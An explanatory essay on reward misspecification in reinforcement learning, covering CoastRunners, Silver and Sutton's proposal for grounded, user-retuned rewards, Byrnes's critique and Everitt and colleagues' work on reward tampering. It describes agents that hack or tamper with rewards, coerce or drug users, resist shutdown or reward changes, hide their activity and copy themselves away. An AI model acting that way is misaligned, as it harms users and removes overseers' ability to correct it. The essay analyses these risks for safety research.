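# Reward misspecification in agents that learn from their own experience

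## What a reward function is, and what changes when an agent gathers its own data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment (a board game, a simulated road network, a real office), receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards. The reward function is the rule that computes this number. Engineers write the rule themselves or train a second program to supply it. If the rule measures something slightly different from what they want, which is called reward misspecification, the agent learns to do what the rule measures, sometimes with great skill.

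### The loop, the return and the value function

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) divide time into steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state of the environment, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and observes a new state, $S_{t+1}$. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It distinguishes only two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also drive home to recharge. The robot earns 1 point for each can it collects and loses 3 if its battery runs flat, because someone then has to rescue it.

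A robot that chased only the next reward would never recharge, since the trip home earns nothing. What the agent maximises is therefore the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts 0.9, and one that arrives 22 steps ahead counts about 0.11. An endless reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. So an agent that has found a small, endless reward will pass up a larger one that ends the game, if the larger one is worth less than this total. The higher $\gamma$ is, the larger the reward it will pass up.

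The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The value function gives the return the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy from there. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. The simplest method is to average the returns that followed its earlier visits to each state. These estimates let the agent learn from rewards that come late. For example, a chess position that usually leads to a win gets a high value, so the agent can credit the moves that led there without waiting for the game to end.

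By convention, the reward is calculated outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat only what the agent can change at will as part of the agent, and they put the reward outside it because the reward defines the task. In a sealed simulation, it is fair to assume that the agent can't change how its reward is calculated. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind survey of the problem, that this assumption fails in the real world, where the agent's actions can affect the computer that stores the reward function or the person whose preferences it is meant to satisfy. Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces it.

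### Three ways to train a policy

The oldest alternative to learning from reward is imitation. People first collect examples that each pair a situation with the right response, and training then adjusts the system until its responses match. Nothing the system does changes the dataset. This feedback is instructive, meaning that it supplies the correct action whatever the system did. A driving program trained on recordings of human drivers learns this way, and so does a language model during its first and longest phase of training, when it learns to predict the next word of human text.

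As Krakovna and colleagues observe, people often find it easier to judge whether a result is good than to specify a good result. Reinforcement learning from human preferences builds on this. A person compares two outputs, such as two video clips of a robot or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its score serves as the reward. The system being trained produces its own outputs, so they can differ greatly from anything its trainers wrote. But the score predicts only what a person would think on seeing the output, so the system can receive it before anything happens in the world. For example, a travel plan can score well even if nobody has taken the trip. Knox, in a set of lecture slides titled *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, doubts that such a score is a reward function in the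 usual sense.

When an agent learns from experience, it acts and the environment's response supplies the reward. Sutton and Barto call this feedback evaluative, because the agent learns how good its action was but not whether another would have been better. It can only find that out by trying other actions, so it must divide its time between actions that have produced high reward before and actions it knows little about.

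Trial and error also changes where the data come from. An agent's next batch of training data comes from following its current policy. If the agent finds a part of its environment that yields high reward, it returns there, gathers more data about it, and becomes better at exploiting it. Nobody assembles or reviews these data before the agent learns from them. In imitation learning, by contrast, the dataset lacks any strategy that no human demonstrator used, whether brilliant or perverse.

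That missing material is also what makes learning from experience attractive. Knox argues that a well-posed reinforcement learning problem can lead to performance far beyond what people can demonstrate or identify by comparison, though he adds that long-run reward is harder to work with than demonstrations or preferences. Developers now combine the methods. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, describes the usual recipe for today's large models as training on vast amounts of internet data, followed by reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and coding.

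How much an agent can surprise its designer depends on the environment. The can-collecting robot has two choices when its battery is high and three when it is low, which makes six fixed rules of behaviour. A designer could list all six and calculate what each earns. Now suppose that the robot controls its own wheels and arm and can go anywhere in the building. If it earns one point per can, it could tip out its bin and collect the same cans again, or take full cans off people's desks and empty them. This environment is open-ended, meaning that the designer cannot list its situations and possible strategies in advance. Most environments where people want to use agents are open-ended.

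### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The true objective is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. In training, they use a proxy reward instead. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a video recommendation service. Its engineers may care about users' well-being, but well-being is hard to measure, so they reward clicks or minutes watched.

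Some differences between the written reward and the intended one do no harm. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy, depending on the task. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point for each step until it gets out, so the best policy is to take the quickest exit. If an engineer adds 2 to the reward for each step, the agent earns a point for every step it spends inside, and the best policy is never to leave.

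For this reason, the useful definitions are based on ranking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. A slightly narrower definition works better for agents that maximise reward: reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the true objective that changes which behaviour scores best. This definition ignores mistakes in ranking behaviours that no well-trained agent would settle on, but it also leaves out some errors that slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a bad output with a middling proxy score can delay training for a while even if the best output still scores highest.

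The sizes of the rewards also have to be right, not just their order, because an agent chooses among gambles. Knox considers a car that earns 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Any passenger would rank the outcomes in that order. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ on average, which is more than the 0 for staying parked, even though most passengers would rather stay at home. People have much weaker intuitions about the sizes of rewards than about their order.

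Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds and take all their examples from road traffic. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still cites this scheme in its account of the field.

- **Wrong weights** (misweighting). A city wants short journeys and also wants cars to accelerate gently, which keeps emissions down. The reward includes both but counts acceleration for too little, and emissions rise.
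- **Wrong measure of the concept** (ontological misspecification). The city wants less congestion and measures it by the average speed of the cars instead of the average length of a commute. The two usually improve together. They come apart if a controller holds a few cars at an on-ramp indefinitely so that the rest can go faster, a trick that the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations did learn.
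- **Too narrow a scope.** Monitoring every road costs too much, so the city monitors only the highways. Congestion moves to the side streets, where nobody is measuring it.

The first kind looks the easiest to repair, since the designers have thought of everything that matters and need only adjust the weights. In the other two, the designers left something out, and adjusting the existing weights will not add it.

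Reward hacking occurs when an agent with a misspecified reward earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. It is also called specification gaming, and Krakovna and colleagues compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework, gets the marks and learns nothing. Definitions differ. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues covers only cases in which optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines it relative to a range of behaviours. An agent pursues a proxy that is reasonable within that range and ends up doing worse on the true objective outside it. This definition helps explain why designers so often fail to foresee the problem, since the reward works for the behaviours they think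 to test.

### The boat that would not finish the race

The standard illustration is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game on which OpenAI researchers were training agents in 2016. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and used it as the reward.

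The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared shortly after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally, so anyone who saw only the scores would have thought it raced extremely well.

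In Pan and colleagues' scheme, this is a wrong measure of the concept, because the reward tracked points instead of progress. But the reward function was only part of the problem. Dharna and colleagues note that the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the targets had been placed a little differently or the lagoon had been absent. Whether a reward causes trouble can depend on the track, so a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together. This is hard in an open-ended environment, where the agent can always encounter another feature that lets it score points without making progress.

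The episode also illustrates the difference between three ways of training. OpenAI observed that an agent that imitated human players would have headed for the finish, because nearly all human players do. The post also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The team's agent used neither imitation nor human feedback and was free to search for points on its own.

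### Why Go and chess escaped

The great successes of reinforcement learning came in games where the reward matched the true objective. In chess the natural reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Winning is the true objective, the rules define a win exactly, and a computer can check for one without error. Knox points out that if a win earns 1 and anything else 0, the expected return is the probability of winning, so there is no gap between reward and objective for an agent to exploit. A different reward could still create one. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. In their view, the reward should specify the goal and leave the agent to work out how to reach it.

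With a reward like that, unexpected behaviour is welcome. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played its 37th move on the fifth line of the board, although players learn from childhood to play this type of move on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and human players have since adopted the idea. The same kind of search found both Move 37 and the lagoon in the boat race, but only Go's reward was exactly right.

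### Three views and five questions

Outside board games, rewards are hardly ever exactly right, and researchers disagree about what to do instead. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from their own interactions rather than from human data, a shift that Sutton (2025) presents in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. They think rewards can come from the world and designers can adjust them as the agent learns. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably take this form, but argues that nobody yet knows a reward function that a very capable agent could safely maximise. A third group wants human judgement to remain part of the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes one of this group's methods, inverse reward design, in which the agent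 infers the intended objective from the proxy reward and the training environment.

Choosing among these views depends on five questions, most of which evidence can help answer. Does a wrong reward do more harm when an agent learns from interaction than when it learns from a fixed dataset? What do designers do when rewards are rare or come long after the actions that led to them? Can easily measured signals stand in for goals that are hard to measure? Do people find the faults in a reward in time to correct them? How much human judgement does the process need?

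## The case for taking rewards from the world

When people train a language model on human preferences, its reward depends on what someone thinks of an answer before anyone acts on it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this human prejudgement. They argue that it usually stops an agent from finding strategies better than the ones its raters already appreciate, and they want agents to be rewarded for the results of their actions. They sketch a method for doing this but report no experiment with it.

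### A ceiling at the rater's judgement

Suppose a health assistant drafts two exercise plans, and a doctor scores them 8 and 4 out of 10. Training makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the second less likely. If the second plan would have helped the patient more, nobody finds out, because nobody tries it. After thousands of such scores, the assistant is very good at writing plans that doctors like, and it has unlearned any good ideas that doctors undervalue.

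Go players doubted AlphaGo's Move 37 when they saw it, so a program that learned from their scores for each move, rather than from the results of games, would probably have learned not to play it.

Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to whole systems of thought. An agent trained to reason like humans might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits 5,000 years ago, God 1,000 years ago, and Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People moved beyond each of these by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that can't test the ideas it inherits will keep repeating what people already believe.

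Their main recent evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that software can check every step. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checking software, and became the first program to achieve a medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

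This argument is most convincing where the merit of an idea shows only after someone has tried it, as with a drug or a diet. It is weaker where people can recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. A mathematician who would never have found a proof can often follow it and see that it is right. Human ratings therefore limit an agent to what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do themselves. The essay's claim that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" is too strong.

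AlphaGo and AlphaProof also had an exact test of success, which most agents lack. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this difficulty. In their account, earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered simulators with a single, precisely defined reward, but did not progress to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. Their proposal for rewards is an attempt to extend reinforcement learning to those problems.

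### Rewards from measured consequences

A grounded reward is one that a program computes from an action's measured effects on the environment, with no person judging the action in advance. In the essay's examples, a health assistant could earn reward for changes in its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could earn it for exam results, and a scientific agent working on global warming for measured carbon dioxide levels. An agent looking for a stronger material could use the tensile strength that a simulator calculates.

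Grounded rewards can still come from people. Silver and Sutton contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Both give human opinions, but the eater reports a consequence of what the agent did. So does a user who reports how tired they are after exercise or how bad a headache is. In a footnote, the essay compares the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although much of that experience is of people.

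The essay lists more than twenty such signals, including error rates, energy consumption, profit, sales, visits and likes. The last few call for caution, because the video service in Pan and colleagues' example went wrong by rewarding clicks and minutes watched, which are just as measurable. There is separate evidence on whether such signals track what people want.

By this definition, the CoastRunners score was also a grounded reward. No human rater limited what the agent could discover, and it discovered the lagoon. Grounding a reward removes the limit that raters impose, but it doesn't ensure that the reward measures the right thing. To address that problem, Silver and Sutton rely on another mechanism, which changes the reward as the agent learns.

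### A reward that the user can retune

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes making the reward function a neural network, because an agent that maximises one fixed grounded signal is hard to steer and people want assistants that can pursue whatever goal the user has. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return Spanish exam results for one who wants help with Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then adjusts the network so that it chooses and combines signals better.

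Silver and Sutton describe this in words as a "bi-level optimisation process", meaning one optimisation inside another. In symbols, let $x_t$ stand for the signals from the environment at time $t$, and $u_t$ for what the user has said so far, including the goal. The reward network has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and gives the reward $r_\theta(x_t, u_t)$. At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return under the current reward:

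$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_\theta(x_t, u_t)\Big]$$

At the upper level, the system looks for the parameters whose resulting policy earns the best feedback from the user, $f_t$:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t f_t\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that might happen. The lower level runs constantly and needs only sensor readings. The upper level needs input from the user only occasionally, so according to the essay, a small amount of human data should support a large amount of autonomous learning.

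This example uses invented numbers to show how one correction might go. A user types "improve my fitness". The daily reward is the number of steps in thousands plus $w$ times the hours of sleep, where $w$ is one of the parameters in $\theta$. Resting heart rate is left out because it changes slowly. The agent can persuade its user to follow any of three routines.

| Routine | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward at $w=1$ | Reward at $w=4$ | Reward at $w=8$ | User's satisfaction (out of 5) |
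|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks before dawn | 16 | 6 | **22** | 40 | 64 | 2 |
| A walk at lunchtime | 10 | 8 | 18 | **42** | 74 | 4 |
| Long lie-ins | 3 | 9 | 12 | 39 | **75** | 5 |

At first $w$, the weight on sleep, is 1, and the agent settles on the walks before dawn. After two weeks the user rates their satisfaction 2 out of 5 and complains of being tired. The rating alone does not show which parameter is wrong, so the system has to try changes or use the complaint. It raises $w$ to 4. Lunchtime walks now score best, so the agent switches to them, and satisfaction rises to 4 out of 5. Silver and Sutton have this kind of repair in mind, and it did not require anyone to know the right weight beforehand.

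A smaller correction would have had no effect. At $w = 2$ the walks before dawn still score 28 against 26 for the lunchtime walk, so the user would have kept getting up early and the rating would have stayed at 2. The system could then easily have concluded that sleep wasn't the problem. Behaviour changes only when the ranking of the routines changes, which happens here as $w$ passes 3.

The lie-ins reveal a deeper weakness. Since satisfaction rose when $w$ did, the system may raise $w$ again. Once $w$ passes 7, long lie-ins score best, and the delighted user gives 5 out of 5 but barely walks. This follows from the upper level's equation, which includes satisfaction but not fitness. The correction would work again only if the user noticed the problem and marked the assistant down, as a careful user might after a few months.

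A footnote in the essay makes nearly the same point about the structure. It says that the user's feedback can be treated as the agent's single overall reward, and the adjustable reward beneath it as a means of maximising that feedback. The scheme therefore still has a proxy reward at the top, namely human opinion. This opinion is better informed than prejudgement, because the user has lived with the results. But if Byrnes is right that nobody knows a reward function that a very capable agent could safely maximise, user feedback needs the same scrutiny as heart rate.

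The two equations also separate the levels more neatly than a real system would, because the lower one treats $\theta$ as fixed while the agent plans. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months or years using a world model, which is a learned predictor of what will follow from each action. In their example, a health assistant predicts how a recommendation will affect its user's heart rate and sleep, and how the conversation with the user will go. If an agent can predict complaints and plans past the next adjustment of its reward, it could get more reward by preventing the complaints. It might do this by giving better advice or by choosing its words well.

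### *Reward is Enough* and its critics

The proposal stems partly from an earlier, broader paper, *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities associated with it, such as perception, language and social skill. One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is to avoid hunger. To get enough nuts, it has to recognise them, climb for them, store them for winter, remember where they are and keep other squirrels from finding out. No one needs to specify these abilities separately, because pursuing a simple goal in a complicated world requires them all. In another example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might need, among other skills, to be able to persuade children to make less mess.

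Silver and Sutton repeat this argument briefly and more cautiously in their 2025 essay. They write that a single signal may be enough to produce broad ability, but that on the face of it this does not give people an AI they can steer towards whatever they want. They are right to separate the two, because the 2021 hypothesis is only about how capable an agent becomes. For example, a very capable kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might work out that the kitchen stays cleanest when nobody cooks.

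Peter Vamplew and colleagues published a direct reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They object to compressing everything an agent should care about into a scalar, or single number. They argue that a single number cannot account for some of the ways animals and people balance conflicting goals, such as food and safety. Even if it could produce intelligence, they say, it would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical conduct. They would instead use a list of rewards, one for each objective, and make the trade-offs explicit.

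The fitness example illustrates their concern. With $w$ at 4, the lunchtime routine scores 42, but getting the user to walk 20,000 steps a day on six hours' sleep scores 44. In a weighted sum, enough of one good thing makes up for any loss of another. A neural network could instead learn to give no credit for steps when sleep falls below seven hours, but it would have to learn this from a user who had already lost the sleep.

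*Reward is Enough* considered specialised alternatives, including learning with several objectives, and argued that a solution to the general problem would also solve these special cases. That is a fair argument about what an agent can do, but it is less useful to someone who wants to inspect the trade-off an agent is making, because a single reward number hides it.

A different objection concerns what rewards can express at all. David Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), proved that no reward function that depends only on the current state of the environment can capture certain tasks. Precup and Singh, two of the four people behind *Reward is Enough*, were among its authors. A small example gives the idea. A robot should water a plant exactly once a day, in the morning or in the evening, and its reward depends only on the time of day and on whether it waters.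 Write $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the morning reward with and without watering, and $e_1$ and $e_0$ for the evening. Then

$$(m_1 + e_0) + (m_0 + e_1) = (m_1 + e_1) + (m_0 + e_0).$$

The two good days together earn the same total reward as the day with two waterings and the day with none. So whatever numbers the designer picks, both good days can't earn more than both bad ones. The fix is to make the reward depend on whether the plant has already been watered.

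Michael Bowling and colleagues followed this up in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), which works out the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for a reward of the usual kind to represent them. This line of criticism has less force against Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal, because their reward network can take the whole history of interaction as input. Vamplew and colleagues' objection applies in full, because the network still outputs one number.

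### What Silver and Sutton claim about safety

Silver and Sutton make three arguments that learning from experience could help with safety. They also say that it will increase certain risks and that more research is needed.

They argue first that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, while a fixed system may go on doing what used to work. The learning agent could work around broken hardware or adjust to a pandemic. They think it could also recognise that its behaviour is upsetting people, and change it. This last ability is valuable only if upsetting people lowers the agent's reward, as it does in the fitness example, where complaints lower $f_t$. An agent rewarded for sales would learn to notice distress when distress affects sales.

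The most important argument here is that people can correct a wrong reward gradually. Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment of an AI that maximises paperclip production until it has used up the Earth. In their version, people show concern while the only problem is an excess of paperclips, and the reward function changes in response. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set targets for one another and revise them when someone games the system. Managers regularly revise targets this way, and it often works.

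Correcting a misaligned reward works when the harm is visible early, the people who see it have a say in the reward, and the damage can be undone. The essay claims only that such rewards can "often" be corrected, and it admits that, as with goals that people set for each other, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". That caveat is mild given that the essay's example is the end of the world, which can't be undone. A company that pays the wrong bonus for a year loses some money but can still change the bonus.

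Silver and Sutton's remaining argument is about speed. An agent that learns from physical experience has to wait for slow processes such as drug trials, and they suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. It probably does in medicine. But the limit is weakest in the areas where the method has worked best so far. AlphaProof produced its hundred million proofs without waiting for anything except computers, and an agent that writes code and runs the tests also waits only for computers.

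Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and so require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". They add that systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Gradual correction depends on someone seeing what the agent is doing and having the chance to object, and by their own account this way of training may make both harder.

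### What the two men have said since

Silver has since left DeepMind to build such a system. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, launched publicly in April 2026 with $1.1 billion in funding, at a valuation of about $5 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026), it is using reinforcement learning to create a "superlearner" that endlessly discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

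These statements describe what the system should learn. In the launch statement quoted by Tech.eu, Silver wrote about discovering new knowledge from experience, but he did not mention which rewards the superlearner would maximise or how people would correct them. In September the company hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, including a head of reinforcement learning. It confirmed the hires but declined to comment further (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

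Taken literally, the phrase about human data is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, because the two-level scheme needs user feedback to correct the reward. Perhaps the company counts feedback as experience, as the essay does with the dog. Or it may plan to start in settings such as mathematics, where a checker can provide the entire reward and there is no user to satisfy. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because only a reward that includes human feedback has the correction mechanism that Silver and Sutton cited as reassurance.

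Sutton has said more about goals, mostly in general terms. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the reward function arbitrary. He said it is winning for a chess player, may be nuts for a squirrel, and for animals in general is gaining pleasure and avoiding pain. He thought there should also be a reward for improving one's understanding of the environment. On this view, the theory of learning takes the reward as given and explains how an agent comes to pursue it, so a designer can't use the theory to decide which reward to choose.

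Rich Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital summarises what the two call the big world hypothesis on the page for its podcast interview with them, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating. A reward function is also an approximation, of what people want, so the hypothesis gives a reason to keep adjusting rewards and to doubt that anyone will get one right at the start.

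In 2025 Sutton gave talks on a design called OaK, in which the agent sets many of its own goals. It picks out features of its experience that seem useful, such as being near a door or holding a tool, and creates a subtask of learning to bring each one about. This could spare designers from writing intermediate goals by hand. The subtasks serve a main reward, which still comes from outside the agent.

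## The case that no known reward function is safe to maximise

Byrnes thinks that Silver and Sutton's plan for the reward would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which he published in April 2025, he considers what would happen if developers trained a sufficiently capable agent on any reward function now known. He concludes that the agent would not care whether people lived or died, and would cooperate with them only while that served its own ends. His argument has three main premises:

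1. An agent can raise every reward signal that anyone has proposed, human approval included, by coercing people or by interfering with the measurement.
2. Adjusting the parameters of a reward does not help if every setting has this fault.
3. Developers usually fix a faulty reward by training the agent, watching what it does and changing whatever went wrong. This stops working once the agent can plan around the fix.

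### Forced exercise and the paint shaker

Byrnes starts from the fitness assistant whose reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps. The assistant could get more steps by threatening to kill its user unless they exercise endlessly, and it would then have a reason to stop the user from switching it off. If the reward counts the steps that a wearable tracker records, the assistant could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could add hours of sleep by drugging the user. A Spanish tutor with a five-year goal could bribe or threaten the examiner.

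A better tracker would stop the agent from faking steps with a paint shaker, but not from forcing the user to exercise. A user who exercises under threat takes the steps, so the measurement is accurate, but the reward leaves out everything else the user cares about.

Adding human approval to the reward gives the agent another signal to maximise. Silver and Sutton hope that an agent will notice human distress and change course. Byrnes replies that the agent could score higher by forcing people to give good feedback, or by altering them so that they show more happiness.

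Byrnes supports this premise with examples, and he challenges anyone to write down a reward function. He promises to explain how an agent could exploit it. This doesn't prove the premise, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody has found it. Mathematics is the hardest case for his argument, because nobody can bribe or threaten the software that checks AlphaProof's proofs. But a computer has to store the result of each check, so an agent that could alter that computer's memory could still give itself a passing result.

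### Why retuning the reward does not help

In the fitness example, raising $w$, the weight on sleep, from 1 to 4 ended the walks before dawn. Now suppose the assistant can also force its user to walk 40,000 steps a day and then drug them for 12 hours. This routine scores $40 + 12w$, which is 52 at $w=1$, 88 at $w=4$ and 136 at $w=8$, while the best voluntary routines score 22, 42 and 75. No positive weight on sleep makes a voluntary routine win. Byrnes imagines a reward with a hundred adjustable parameters, where every setting is dangerous, and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

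Besides weighing a user's step count against their sleep, a neural network could take in the user's complaints and learn to give a very low reward for coercion, so a large enough family of reward functions might contain a safe one. But however many parameters the network has, it can only penalise coercion that shows up in its inputs, and a capable agent can influence those inputs. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

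### When the agent plans around the repair

Developers could have fixed the boat race by rewarding progress past waypoints or removing the targets from the lagoon. Byrnes calls training an agent, observing it and fixing what goes wrong "the usual agent debugging loop". He expects this loop to keep working for some time and to produce impressive and profitable agents.

Byrnes thinks it will fail once an agent is very good at planning in the real world. An agent that expects its developers to shut it down or edit it has reason to prepare, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed has reason to pack a lunch. The agent could prepare by hiding what it is doing and copying itself to other computers. Developers might catch a few clumsy attempts first, but Byrnes thinks they would train away the visible signs and wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

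This assumes that the agent has no concern for people to hold it back. Byrnes thinks that today's language models mostly inherit their friendly behaviour from the human text they learned to imitate. An agent that learned only from rewards would not inherit it. It could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would join the queue only if it already wanted some. Similarly, it could learn exactly what makes people suffer without caring whether they do.

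Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding the assistant only for fitness over the next hour, which would leave it little reason to plan against them. Byrnes accepts that this might help but rejects it because it gives up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of learning from experience, and because he thinks truly general AI will probably need long-term goals. But a company that wants a safe and useful product could reasonably give up some long-term planning.

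### Sutton's answer, and agents that do not exist yet

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by the next day, and Byrnes answered him there. In his wider public statements, Sutton challenges the fear of AI more than he defends any reward function. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether AIs are threatening anyone, said "They don't even exist yet", and wondered whether people were projecting hostility onto something unfamiliar. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 event where Sutton argued that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day.

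Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's own essay makes predictions about agents that don't exist, based on how their algorithms would work. He thinks people can reason about such agents' motives in the same way. This is a fair reply, but Sutton's remark still matters because some of the premises depend more on future agents than others do.

Existing agents already exploit faulty measurements, as the boat did, but none has enough power over people to coerce someone into exercising on pain of death. The premise about parameters is a point of logic that doesn't depend on any particular agent, except that it relies on the first premise holding for every parameter setting. The claim that repair fails depends most on future agents, because it requires one that can keep outplanning its own developers. Byrnes agrees that repair works on today's systems.

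His argument is also about a particular kind of agent, a version of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It would combine a policy, a value function and a world model for planning, and nearly all of its behaviour would come from reward. Today's language models get much of their behaviour from human text, so his argument applies to them only partly. He does report a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour as companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

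### The theory of reward tampering

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) ask whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, to work out whether an agent could gain by influencing a given part of the system. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input.

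Take the reward function first. Let $R(s_k;\theta_k)$ be the reward at step $k$, where $s_k$ is the state of the world and $\theta_k$ stands for the parameters of the reward function at that moment. Leaving out discounting, an ordinary agent at step $t$ looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} R(s_k;\theta_k)\Big].$$

If the agent can change $\theta$, it may earn more reward by changing it than by doing its job. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per can and collects 10 cans a day. Over five days it can earn 50 points. It could instead spend the first day editing its reward function so that each can counts for 100 points, and then earn 4,000 over the other four days.

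Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a remedy called current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent evaluates the whole future with the parameters it has now:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} R(s_k;\theta_t)\Big].$$

By this calculation, the robot would get only 40 points if it edited the reward, 1 for each can it collected afterwards, so it keeps collecting and gets 50.

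The remedy can give the robot an incentive to resist correction. Suppose the designers plan to switch its reward from cans to bottles on the third day. If the robot judges the future by cans and expects to start chasing bottles, it has a reason to prevent the switch. Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that ignores such changes and plans as if it will pursue its current reward forever. This agent has no reason to resist correction, but its plans can be inconsistent because it may start long projects that it will later abandon. Silver and Sutton's scheme changes the reward repeatedly, so its designers would have to choose between these two kinds of agent.

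Attaching a step tracker to a paint shaker tampers with the information used to calculate reward. One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's own model of the world instead of from the raw sensor reading. An assistant that knows the tracker is on a paint shaker would then get no reward for the steps it records. Designers would need to find the part of the learned model that represents the steps a person actually took, which is difficult in a large neural network.

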